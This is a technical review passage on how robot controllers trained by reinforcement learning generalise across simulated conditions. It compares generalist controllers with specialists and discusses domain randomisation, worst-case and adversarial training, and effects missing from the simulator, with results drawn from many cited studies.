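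Engineers can also narrow the range of starting states at test time instead of widening the training distribution. *Prepare Before You Act* (2025) derives an approximate upper bound on the gap between performance in training and performance on new starts that grows with the variance of the states. Its system therefore rearranges the scene before the main controller acts. A network trained on videos of people estimates whether the controller is likely to succeed from the current arrangement. If not, a second network plans how to move the objects into a more familiar arrangement, and a separate controller carries out the plan.

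### Starts that training never included

A controller sometimes handles starts outside its training range, and how well it does depends partly on the system it controls. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied linear systems with a controller that multiplies the state by a matrix. They trained it to minimize the state's squared distance from zero, with no penalty on commands. They deliberately used too few starts to determine the matrix, so infinitely many controllers were perfect on the training starts but differed elsewhere, and they asked which one gradient descent would find.

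Suppose a controller is trained to return two carts to zero. In training, the first cart always starts away from zero and the second always starts at zero. If the carts are independent, the second never moves during training. Razin and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting from a controller that sends no commands, never learns to respond to directions of the state that weren't visited in training. If the second cart starts away from zero at test time, it therefore stays where it is.

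Now suppose that, without a command, each cart's displacement passes to the other at every step. The first trial takes the system through both directions, and the controller learns to correct both, even though every trial still begins with the first cart. For a system of this kind with D coordinates and trials of H steps, the error on unseen starts is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

of what it would be for a controller that ignored them. For two carts and 18 steps, that is 1%. For five coordinates, it is 64% with 5 steps and about 10% with 20. Longer trials help because the system passes through the unfamiliar states more often.

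In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. Here, the smallest-weight solution ignores the unseen directions, and gradient descent finds a different one.

Most real systems lie between these two cases. Razin and colleagues' main theorem shows that when a system's dynamics matrix is random, a single step of gradient descent reduces the expected error on unseen starting states. The guaranteed reduction is tiny because the theorem only allows very small training steps. With five coordinates and five time steps, it is at most about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. The theorem does not cover later steps of training. In experiments with systems of that size, fully trained controllers did far better than the guarantee on random systems, though not perfectly, and showed no improvement on systems that stay in the directions where they start.

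Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to hold a simulated pendulum upright and to bring a simulated drone to a fixed height. An untrained network sends commands close to zero, so the pendulum and the drone fell in the first rounds of training. Training therefore included states below the starting heights, and the trained controllers later performed almost perfectly from unseen, lower starts. For the drone, success varied with the distance from the training starts. The researchers also built other controllers that did well from the training starts but failed from unseen ones.

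The pendulum and HalfCheetah may therefore tolerate narrow training for different reasons. The pendulum falls through unfamiliar states during training, so its controller learns to deal with them. If Reda and colleagues are right, HalfCheetah settles from an unfamiliar start into states its controller encountered in training. The walker has neither advantage because it falls over, which ends the trial in the standard task.

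### Drift away from the training states

A controller's own errors can lead it into unfamiliar states even from a familiar start. This is a particular problem when a network learns to copy optimal commands instead of learning from its own trials. *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (Han, 2023) describes networks trained on optimal paths computed from many starts. Their errors on both the training data and held-out data were fairly small, yet they controlled the system badly. A small error in one command moves the system slightly off the optimal path, which makes the next command slightly worse, and the errors build up. Late in a trial, the network receives states that hardly occur in its data. The estimator that Yu and colleagues trained for their universal policy failed in the same way.

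Han argues that adding starting states where the controller does badly can't remove the mismatch, because the new paths are still optimal paths and the controller doesn't follow them. Han's method instead runs the trained controller up to a chosen time, computes the optimal paths from the states it reaches, and retrains on them. It then repeats this from a later time. For a simulated drone landing over 16 time units, the method restarted at times 10 and 14.

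Han proves the benefit for a single coordinate whose rate of change is the command, with noise of size ε in the computed paths. Both methods get N computed paths for each of the T units of time. The table gives the excess cost from a fixed start.

| Method | Excess cost | Excess cost for T = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All paths computed from the initial time | (T² + 1)ε²/(NT) | about 16 ε²/N |
| Paths recomputed from the states reached | at most 3ε²/N | at most 3 ε²/N |

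The first cost grows in proportion to the length of the trial, while the second stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the network already responds correctly to the state and only has to learn an offset at each time, so it separates the effect of drift from the difficulty of learning the response.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is less exposed to this kind of drift because it trains in the states that its own commands lead to. It loses this protection when something other than its commands affects the machine's motion, such as a push or physical parameters that differ from those in training.

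## Wide-trained controllers against specialists on the specialists' own conditions

The most direct way to measure how much wide training reduces performance on a narrow condition is to train one controller on all the conditions and a specialist on each, then compare them on the specialist's own condition. Researchers did this in several simulated experiments published in 2026. The generalist's success rate ranged from equal to the specialist's to about 38 percentage points lower. The conditions were mostly maps, racetracks, camera mounts and airframes rather than masses and frictions, but regret has the same meaning.

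### Four kinds of map

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to drive a small wheeled robot to a goal using a laser scanner. Their simulator generates four kinds of map: sparse maps with scattered obstacles, mazes with narrow corridors, graph maps with passages that meet at odd angles, and maps assembled from tiles to resemble places such as warehouses and caverns. Four specialists each trained on one kind, and a fifth controller trained on all four, drawn with equal probability. The team trained each controller for 100 million simulated steps with each of three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of successful trips on 1,000 new maps of each kind.

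| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiled | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The combined controller beat the specialist on mazes and graph maps and trailed it by less than half a point on the other two. Across the four kinds of map, the combined controller averaged 91.5%, and using the right specialist for each averaged 91.2%. Each figure comes from 3,000 trips, so chance could produce a difference of about a point on mazes, and these results are best read as ties. The combined controller had only a quarter as much training on each kind of map as the specialist for that map.

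The specialists had learned different habits. On mazes, the sparse specialist drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of trips. The maze specialist had learned to move fast along corridors, and on open ground it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. One controller can have both habits because the laser scan shows whether walls are nearby.

A controller can match a specialist and still perform poorly. The wide-trained controller and the maze specialist both failed on about a quarter of the mazes, where a robot without memory can drive into the same dead end repeatedly. In a further experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained controllers on all four kinds of map with a reward for progress along a planned route. The memoryless version solved 70.3% of mazes, and a version with memory solved 81.0%, more than the memoryless maze specialist. When the controller also received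 the directions of the next stretches of the planned route, it solved 98.8%.

### Lap times on racetracks

A generalist can lose speed without a drop in its success rate. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a generalist to race drones through gates. It trained on 96 simulated tracks at a time, and the training program replaced a track when the return on it stopped improving, about 3,000 times in all. They also trained a specialist on each of four human-designed tracks, which the generalist never trained on.

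| Track | Specialist, seconds per lap | Generalist, seconds per lap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 9% |

Green and colleagues report that the generalist is 14.52% slower on average, with the difference taken as a share of the generalist's lap time. As a share of the specialist's lap time, the average difference is 18%.

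The generalist completed 69.8% of its trials on 40 tracks it had never seen, while the specialists completed none. Green and colleagues also score controllers by success divided by lap time, and on that measure the generalist scored 7.4 times as high as the best earlier method. The specialists had in effect memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate to the Figure8 track, on the path the specialist already flew, the drone cleared the gate and then crashed.

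### Whether the controller can detect what varies

A laser scan shows the kind of map, but other differences are harder to detect. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, trained one controller for a drone with one to four depth cameras, each with a random position, angle and lens. Their software merges the camera readings into one image of the distances around the drone. A second image, the mask, marks which directions the cameras cover.

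Rehberg and Alexis drew eight camera layouts at random, two for each number of cameras, and trained a specialist on each until it stopped improving. On average, the specialists reached the goal in 95% of trials and crashed in 3%, while the generalist reached it in 93% and crashed in 5%. The generalist's success rate over the whole family of layouts was 88%, so these eight were probably easier than most, and its shortfall against a specialist could be larger on awkward layouts. They also trained specialists with a different network, designed for single-camera drones. On six single-camera layouts, the generalist succeeded in 90% of trials and those specialists in 88%.

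Generalising across airframes is harder. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) randomised the mass of simulated drones and the position, tilt and strength of their rotors. One generalist received a matrix describing the accelerations that each rotor on its airframe can produce. Another had to infer the airframe from its recent history. The table gives the percentage of airframes that completed a looping flight without crashing.

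| Controller | Six rotors | Four rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each airframe | 98 | 97 |
| Generalist with memory and the description | 85 | 80 |
| Generalist with memory only | 38 | 58 |

Each controller trained for only five minutes, and only the specialists received the propeller speeds. Both conditions favour the specialists. In a narrower family of airframes, with all rotors in one plane and pointing up, the informed generalist succeeded every time. Elsewhere, it tended to fail on airframes that the specialists also flew less accurately.

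The form of the information matters as well, and training doesn't always teach a network to use the information it needs. The six-rotor generalist succeeded on 85% of airframes when given the matrix but 54% when given the rotors' raw positions and angles, although the matrix is calculated largely from those quantities. Rehberg and Alexis had a similar result with the mask. Their full method also trains the network to reconstruct the mask and the distance image from its internal summary of them. Removing both the mask and this extra task lowered success from 88% to 76%, while removing only the task lowered it to 66%.

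### Practice on each condition

The largest loss comes from a simulated robot hand that handles ten objects. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), each specialist trained on one object for 1,000 updates, and a joint controller trained on all ten for 10,000, so the total number of updates was equal. Inputs, rewards and network settings were also the same. The specialists averaged 94.3% success in the final test. The joint controller ended training at 56.0%, but that figure comes from the training run rather than the final test. The researchers then trained another generalist on recordings of the specialists, using only measurements that a real hand could provide, and it reached 68.3%. The 26-point gap between this generalist and the specialists reflects both the wider training and the loss of information that only a simulator can supply.

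The table compares the losses with the amount of practice that each generalist had on the test condition itself.

| Study | What varied | Generalist's practice on the test condition, relative to the specialist's | Loss to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jestel and colleagues | Kind of map | A quarter | None |
| Rehberg and Alexis | Cameras | Almost none on the exact layout | 2 points |
| Konstantaropoulos and colleagues | Six-rotor airframe | Almost none on the exact airframe | 13 points |
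| Green and colleagues | Racetrack | None on the exact track | 18% longer laps |
| *UniDex-ViTac* | Object | Equal | About 38 points |

The generalist with the most practice on its test conditions lost the most, so the share of practice cannot be the main explanation. Comparisons with equal total training budgets show whether one broad training run or several narrow ones makes better use of the same computing. Comparisons in which both sides train until they stop improving show how much wide training reduces performance when practice is plentiful. Rehberg and Alexis come closest to training for that long, at least for the specialists.

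In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied large robot controllers that follow written instructions and keep learning from their own attempts. Controllers that practised more varied tasks did better on tasks they had never practised, especially when a second network, trained to predict future reward, helped to choose or improve their commands. Korniak and colleagues argue that this can save an engineer from training separately for each new task.

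### When training on one condition undoes another

How much practice on one condition helps with another depends on whether the two call for the same changes to the network. Suppose the training range consists of two conditions, with returns J₁ and J₂. Write g₁ and g₂ for their gradients, which are the changes to the weights that raise each return fastest. A specialist for the first condition takes a small step of size η along g₁, which raises J₁ by about η|g₁|². The generalist steps along the average of the two gradients, which changes J₁ by about

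$$\frac{\eta}{2}\big(|g_1|^2+g_1\cdot g_2\big).$$

If the two gradients are identical, the generalist improves as fast as the specialist, even though only half its practice is on that condition. If they are at right angles, it improves half as fast. If they are opposite and equally large, it makes no progress, and if they are opposite and g₂ is larger, its performance on the first condition gets worse.

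Gradients from different conditions can conflict because the controller cannot tell the conditions apart and the same input requires different commands, as with the cart of unknown motor strength. A larger network cannot remove that conflict. Gradients can also conflict when the controller can tell the conditions apart, because the same weights are used for both. A larger network can help in that case.

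Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, compared controllers trained on many tasks with single-task specialists, using 283 simulated tasks that included humanoid robots and video games. They enlarged the value network, which predicts future reward and is needed only during training. A standard algorithm with a small value network did worse when trained on many tasks at once than on single tasks. Their version equalled or beat specialists, though it also added stabilising layers, a different training objective and a learned label for each task. Larger networks had fewer conflicting gradients. Specialists stopped improving with size at about 64 million weights, while the generalist was still improving beyond 250 million.

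In this comparison, the generalist trained for as many simulated steps on each task as that task's specialist, so with 20 tasks it saw 20 times as much data as each specialist. But it needed far less computing per step, and on 20 difficult humanoid tasks it matched the best specialists with a fortieth of the weight updates.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, with ten random seeds per setting. Performance barely changed when they cut the controller's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200, but fell substantially when they made the same cut in the value network. They suggest that the value network needs more capacity because it must predict returns for many different tasks. Engineers may therefore be able to train on a wider range of tasks by using a larger value network, which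 is needed only in training, while keeping the controller on the robot small.

Gradients can also point in similar directions early in training and diverge later. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) divided 256 levels of a video game among different numbers of controllers, from one to 64, keeping the total training at 200 million steps. In both games they tried, the single controller learned fastest at first but then stalled, and the specialists performed better by the end. Jia and colleagues explain that trials on different conditions often begin alike. For example, a robot that has to push chairs of many shapes must always find and approach the chair first.

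A maze experiment shows one way of stalling. A long corridor leads to five possible goals, and a number indicates which one the controller should reach. The number is useless in the corridor, so the controller learned to ignore it and went to the middle goal every time. It had all the information it needed but would have taken many more trials to learn to use it.

When the generalist's training stalled, Jia and colleagues copied it, trained each copy on a few of the conditions where the generalist did worst, and then resumed training the generalist with recordings of the copies as guidance. This raised average success over five runs from 58% to 78% on a set of ten robot-arm tasks. A single network could therefore do much better across all ten tasks than it had with ordinary training, so most of the earlier loss came from the training method rather than from a trade-off between the tasks.

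### How variety can help on a narrow test

A generalist can beat a specialist on the specialist's own condition if training on other conditions teaches it something useful. Nauman and colleagues trained controllers on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared them on the three tasks they all shared. Scores on those three rose with the number of other tasks, most clearly for the largest networks. The humanoid's body was the same in every task, so the controllers could presumably reuse skills such as balancing.

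Variety can also help with exploration. A specialist on a difficult condition may rarely get any reward, while a generalist learns the early part of the task on easier versions and then has a better chance of finishing the difficult one. The fast start that Jia and colleagues saw and the results of Yin and colleagues with varied starting states are consistent with this explanation, but neither experiment tested a wide-trained controller against specialists on a narrow test.

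Wider training may also make learning steadier. Packer and colleagues suspected this when their controllers sometimes did better on the default system after randomised training. In the navigation study, the standard deviation of average success between seeds was 1.1 points for the combined controller and 1.4 to 3.5 points for the specialists. Those averages include maps that the specialists hadn't trained on, so part of the specialists' variation doesn't come from their own conditions. McLean and colleagues found that large networks trained on few tasks gradually lost some of their ability to learn, and that training on more tasks reduced this loss.

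A moderate width sometimes works best, perhaps because variety has both benefits and costs. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths of randomisation for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle range and 0.27 with the wide range. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The researchers attribute the wide range's larger error than the middle range's to conservative behaviour. The narrow range did worse either because it left out some of the test conditions or because training on it went less well.

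In Hamed and colleagues' experiments, the near-nominal test covers exactly the range used for narrow training, so the narrowly trained controllers are the specialists. Controllers trained on wider ranges could do worse than these specialists on that test. The three algorithms, PPO, SAC (which reuses old experience) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model), responded to width in much the same way.

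### Fine-tuning a generalist on one condition

An engineer who knows the narrow condition can train a generalist first and then fine-tune it on that condition alone. Green and colleagues did this for single racetracks, with 100 million further steps at a lower learning rate. The fine-tuned controllers had lower lap times than the specialists trained from scratch and needed 23% as many training iterations on average. The original specialists were therefore not the fastest possible, so the generalist's true regret is larger than the 18% extra lap time measured against them.

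The saving from fine-tuning doesn't account for the steps used to train the generalist. Green and colleagues trained it for 500 million steps, whereas a specialist stopped improving after about 25 million. Fine-tuning saves about 19 million steps per track, so the generalist reduces total computing only when it is used for more than about 26 tracks. For one or two tracks, the reason to start from a generalist is the faster lap.

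The best time to start fine-tuning specialists seems to be when the generalist stops improving. Jia and colleagues found that specialists needed more samples in total if they were copied from the generalist earlier or trained from scratch. Copying the generalist as soon as it stalled or somewhat later gave similar results, but they warn that the behaviour of a generalist trained for too long can become hard to change.

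A controller may lose its other skills when it is fine-tuned. When Green and colleagues trained one agent on four racetracks in turn, with 125 million steps on each, its success on earlier tracks fell to zero every time the track changed. That agent had never had varied training, so a generalist might forget less. Even so, an engineer should keep a copy of the original controller.

Nauman and colleagues adapted a generalist without changing its weights. They trained a simulated hand to handle 85 objects, with a learned label for each. For each of 29 new objects, they tried the existing labels and kept the one that worked best, which took 300 steps of experience. The hand then succeeded more than 90% of the time.

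## Conditions outside the training range

A real robot may be heavier than any simulated robot its controller trained on. It may also differ in a property that the engineer never varied, or in one that the simulator doesn't model, such as springiness in the joints. The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee for such a robot. Some controllers still work in these conditions, but with others the robot falls over within seconds.

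### How errors grow

For the cart that moves from x to x + bu, training on motor strengths b from 0.9 to 1.1 gave a gain of 0.997, and training on 0.1 to 1.9 gave a gain of 0.787. If the real motor has a strength of 2.3, outside both ranges, the specialist's gain multiplies the cart's position by 1 − 0.997 × 2.3, or −1.29, at each step. The cart swings from side to side, and after ten steps it is 13 times as far from zero as it started. The generalist's gain multiplies the position by −0.81 at each step, so after ten steps the cart is at about an eighth of its starting distance.

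A gain of k brings the cart to zero only if b is below 2/k, which is 2.01 for the specialist and 2.54 for the generalist. The generalist therefore works somewhat beyond its training range. Its low gain gives it this margin but also makes it slow on ordinary motors.

The cart's controller has one adjustable number, so its response far from zero follows from its response close to zero. A neural network has thousands, and training adjusts them only for the states it meets in training trials. On an unfamiliar machine, the network's commands are slightly wrong from the start, so the machine drifts from the training states and the errors build up, as they do for a network that copies optimal paths.

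An adaptive controller can also make wrong estimates from its own history. Suppose a controller for the cart estimates the motor's strength from its last command and the resulting movement, then sends the command that would move the cart to zero if the motor had that strength. It limits its estimates to the training range, 0.1 to 1.9. The real motor has the nominal strength of 1, but the track has a slope that the simulator never included, and the cart rolls an extra 0.3 to the right in every step.

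| Step | Position before | Command | Strength estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.79 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.9 (upper limit) |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.16 | 0.1 (lower limit) |
| 5 | 0.45 | −4.46 | 0.93 |
| 6 | −3.72 | | |

In step 3 the cart is almost on zero, so the controller sends a tiny command. The slope moves the cart much further than that command could, which makes the motor look very strong. In step 4 the cart moves right although the controller pushed left. No motor in the training range could do that, so the estimate of the motor's strength drops to the lower limit, and the next command is ten times too large. A static controller with a gain of 0.787 would have settled 0.38 from zero on the same slope.

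Averaging over more steps would make the estimates steadier but still wrong. Wrong estimates sometimes improve control, however. If the controller had kept its first estimate of 0.62, it would have responded to the slope as if the motor were weak, pushed harder and settled only 0.19 from zero. Yu and colleagues similarly found that their policy handled unfamiliar poles better with estimated parameters than with the true ones.

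### Six tasks with fixed, random and extreme parameters

In 2018, Packer and colleagues measured how far controllers trained by reinforcement learning could stray from their training conditions. Besides the cart-pole, they used five simulated tasks:

- MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps
- Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip to a target height within 80 steps
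- Pendulum, which has to stay within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 of 200 steps
- HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have to travel 20 metres

Each task has three versions. The fixed version uses the default parameters, the random version draws each parameter from a range around its default, and the extreme version draws each one from just below or just above that range. Hopper's motor power, for example, is 0.75 in the fixed version, 0.60 to 0.90 in the random version, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme version. Its density and friction vary in the same way. In the extreme version, every parameter is outside its random range at once, so no machine has only one unusual property. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a controller trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one.

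They trained controllers on each version for 15,000 trials and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairs of training and test conditions. They repeated the whole procedure five times, including the search for good training settings. They report three success rates. The first two are for controllers trained and tested on the same version, either fixed or random. The third, which they call extrapolation, is the geometric mean of the success rates for three pairs: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. The table gives the results, in percent, for PPO with an ordinary memoryless network.

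| Task | Fixed to fixed | Random to random | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 78 | 71 | 48 |

The averages understate the drop on most tasks because PPO never learned to hold up the fixed pendulum but sometimes succeeded with the random one. Without the pendulum, the three averages are 94%, 78% and 58%.

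Only one of the three pairs in the extrapolation score, random to extreme, tests a randomised controller on more extreme systems. The other two use controllers trained without variation, so the score doesn't isolate how a widely trained controller performs beyond its range. The summary also leaves out four of the nine pairs, including random to fixed, a narrower test on which random training sometimes beat fixed training. The training curves fit the researchers' suggestion that variation steadies learning. On the cart-pole, runs on the fixed version generally differed most from one another, and runs on the extreme version differed least by the end of training.

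Controllers did better on MountainCar in extrapolation than in the random version, although extrapolation should be harder. Packer and colleagues explain that the extreme version contains many cars with a strong push, which reach the top in far fewer than 110 steps. Their maps of the reward across the parameters support this explanation. Conditions outside the training range can therefore be easier than those inside it, so a high score there doesn't show that the controller extrapolates well.

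Success rates can also fail to reflect worse performance on the fixed system. In videos from one run on the fixed version of HalfCheetah, controllers trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forwards, and their strides became shorter and stiffer as the training became more extreme. They ran more slowly but could recover after falling on their faces and kept their balance after violent leaps. Any controller that covers 20 metres counts as a success, so the 97% and 95% in the table don't reflect the slower gait.

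RL², which trains a recurrent network to adapt, scored 46%, 46% and 34% on the three measures when built on the algorithm A2C, and 22%, 30% and 21% when built on PPO. Plain A2C scored 78%, 77% and 64%. RL² did worse when the network's memory covered more trials. With A2C, its average on the random version fell from 65% with one trial to 46% with two and 41% with five. PPO also did badly with a recurrent network and no RL², which also suggests that controllers with memory are hard to train.

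### Newer benchmarks

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of controllers on a grid of two physical parameters, such as friction and mass, each set from 0.1 to 4.5 times its default. Training values went up to 3.0 times the default. When only one parameter exceeded 3.0, returns stayed high on most tasks, but when both did, returns dropped sharply. The extreme version of Packer and colleagues' benchmark includes only cases where several parameters are unusual at once.

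Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a set of more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb the measurements, the commands or the physics. When they added random noise to HalfCheetah's measurements or commands, performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most for controllers trained without noise.

Training with the disturbance didn't remove the loss in performance. An algorithm designed for changing dynamics did much worse when gravity and wind or the robot's body shape varied than when they stayed constant, even though they also varied in training. Both the training and test conditions differed between the two cases, so some of the loss may only reflect harder conditions. In another experiment from the same study, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits did better with disturbances than without them.

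A controller keeps sending commands when it leaves its training range, so people may not notice a problem until the machine fails. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that detect such shifts during operation by monitoring the controller's measurements and the machine's movements. It was designed for sensor faults, sudden disturbances and slow changes, which tests on single images don't capture.

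### Training on the worst cases

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, changed the training objective from the average over the whole range to the average over the worst systems only:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le Q_\varepsilon(\pi)\big].$$

Q_ε is the return that a share ε of the systems fall below. With ε = 1, the objective is ordinary domain randomisation. As ε approaches zero, the objective becomes the return on the single worst system.

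In each round, EPOpt draws 240 systems, runs one trial on each, and updates the controller using only the worst-performing fraction of trials. Rajeswaran and colleagues used all trials for the first 100 rounds because starting with a small fraction made learning unstable. They suggest that penalising the worst trials too early discourages the exploration needed to find good ones.

One study trained hopper controllers with random mass, friction, joint damping and inertia for 200 rounds, then tested them on a grid of systems. The table gives the returns.

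| Share of trials used | Average return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |
| Trained on the average system only | 1,710 | 414 |

Training on only the worst 10% of trials more than doubled the 10th percentile of performance but lowered both the average and the median by 5%, so a typical hopper did slightly worse. With only the worst 5% of trials, the 10th percentile and the average were both lower than with 10%, perhaps because only 12 trials remained for each update.

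In another experiment, the simulator kept the torso's mass at 6 and varied the other three parameters. The controller still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass too. Varying one factor in training can therefore partly protect a controller against changes in another, presumably because heavy torsos and slippery ground both require a steadier gait.

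Other tests of EPOpt gave mixed results. In Packer and colleagues' benchmark, adding EPOpt to PPO raised the average extrapolation score from 48% to 59%, but about nine of those eleven points came from the pendulum, which plain PPO had failed to learn. EPOpt raised the success rate on random systems from 40% to 81% on Hopper, but lowered the extrapolation score from 86% to 74% on the cart-pole. When added to A2C, EPOpt mostly failed to learn. EPOpt helped only on the three tasks with continuous commands.

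Adversarial training uses a second network, instead of sampling, to find the difficult cases. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained an adversary to push on the simulated robot, for example on the hopper's foot, in ways that lower the controller's return. The two networks took turns training, with one fixed while the other learned. The idea is that a wrong mass or friction affects the robot like an extra force, so a controller that withstands the pushes should also withstand the wrong parameters. The robot's mass and friction kept their standard values throughout training.

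The adversarially trained controllers did better than ordinary ones at most other masses and frictions, and lost little or nothing on the standard system. The best of 50 adversarially trained controllers scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 3,590 on Hopper, while the best of 50 ordinary ones scored 5,093 and 3,614. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and, in extreme cases, prevents any controller from succeeding. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that training against a single adversary did not reliably protect against changed dynamics, and that new adversaries could easily defeat the controller. Training against a group of adversaries, with one picked at random each time, worked better.

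In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial training with plain domain randomisation on five simulated robots, with three physical parameters varying at once. They tested each controller across the whole range and rescaled the scores so that training on the nominal system scores 0 and M2TD3, in which an adversary picks the physical parameters, scores 1.

| Method | Worst system in the range | Average over the range |
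|---|---|---|
| Nominal system only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary that applies forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary that alters the commands | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Adversary that picks the parameters | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomisation did best on average and the adversary that picks the parameters did best in the worst case, which is unsurprising because those are the quantities they optimise. But Pinto and colleagues' method, an adversary that applies forces, did worse on average than training on the nominal system alone on three of the five robots. The worst-case scores varied so much between runs that many of the differences may be due to chance. All the test systems lay inside the training range, so these figures don't measure protection beyond it.

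### Combinations that no machine has

Training against an adversary that chooses the conditions can fail when some of those conditions are impossible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes walking and running tasks in which an unrestricted adversary chose forces so strong that almost no reward was possible, and the controller failed to learn. The paper's method penalises the adversary for infeasible conditions, so the adversary looks for the hardest conditions that a controller can still handle. EPOpt has a milder version of the same problem, because it selects trials with low returns whether or not any controller could have done better.

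When several parameters have wide ranges, some combinations describe impossible machines, even without an adversary. In Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark, the four-legged Ant's torso has a nominal mass of 0.33 and a range of 0.1 to 3.0, while its front leg has a nominal mass of 0.04 and a range of 0.01 to 3.0. The front leg can therefore weigh 30 times as much as the torso, although the nominal torso weighs about eight times as much as the leg. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports disappointing worst-case scores on the Ant and suggests a similar cause, that an Ant with almost no mass and friction moves chaotically, which makes the search for a good controller very noisy.

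These combinations arise because simulators usually draw each parameter independently, while real parameters depend on each other. A heavier limb, for example, usually has more rotational inertia, which is its resistance to turning. Suppose a limb's mass and inertia both range from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, and the two multiples differ by at most 0.1 on any machine that could be built. If the simulator draws them independently and uniformly, 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the simulated limbs are realistic. For a robot with three such limbs, all three are realistic in only 0.19³, or about 0.7%, of trials, and the robots in the remaining trials could not be built.

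Training trials on simulated robots that could not exist add no direct protection, and they can do harm because a static controller has to compromise its behavior to handle those robots too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible or inconsistent parameter combinations can teach a controller the wrong invariances, and recommends plausible ranges with dependencies between the parameters. Eschmann and colleagues used such a dependency when they derived each simulated drone's size from its mass.

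The share of trials on impossible robots probably overstates the waste, since those trials also help the controller with similar real robots. Linking parameters also risks excluding a real machine, such as a long, light pole.

### Effects missing from the simulator

Widening the range of a parameter can't help with an effect that the simulator doesn't contain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* explains why by treating every change in a parameter as an extra torque on the joints. In the simplest case, a joint with inertia M and motor torque τ accelerates according to Mq̈ = τ, where q is its angle and q̈ its acceleration. If the real inertia is M + ΔM, then

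$$M\ddot q=\tau-\Delta M\,\ddot q,$$

so the joint moves like the nominal one with an additional torque of −ΔM q̈. Redrawing the inertia changes the size of this torque, but it stays proportional to the acceleration. The torque from a springy joint is proportional to the angle, so no choice of inertia can reproduce it. Extra damping doesn't help either, because its torque depends on the speed.

The study's method therefore adds torques that aren't tied to any particular physical parameter. At the start of each trial, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights and never trains it. At every step, this network turns the robot's state into disturbances of up to 50 newton metres at the joints and 80 newtons on the body. The disturbance is zero when the state is zero, and half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, so that the controller also learns to walk normally.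 The only physical parameter the method varies is the delay between a command and its effect.

The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms, and compared it with ordinary domain randomisation and a baseline that adds random forces. All the controllers had a recurrent network that summarised recent history. The table gives the average speed in simulation when the robot was told to walk forwards at 0.8 metres per second.

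| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal motors | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Highest damping and friction in the joints | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
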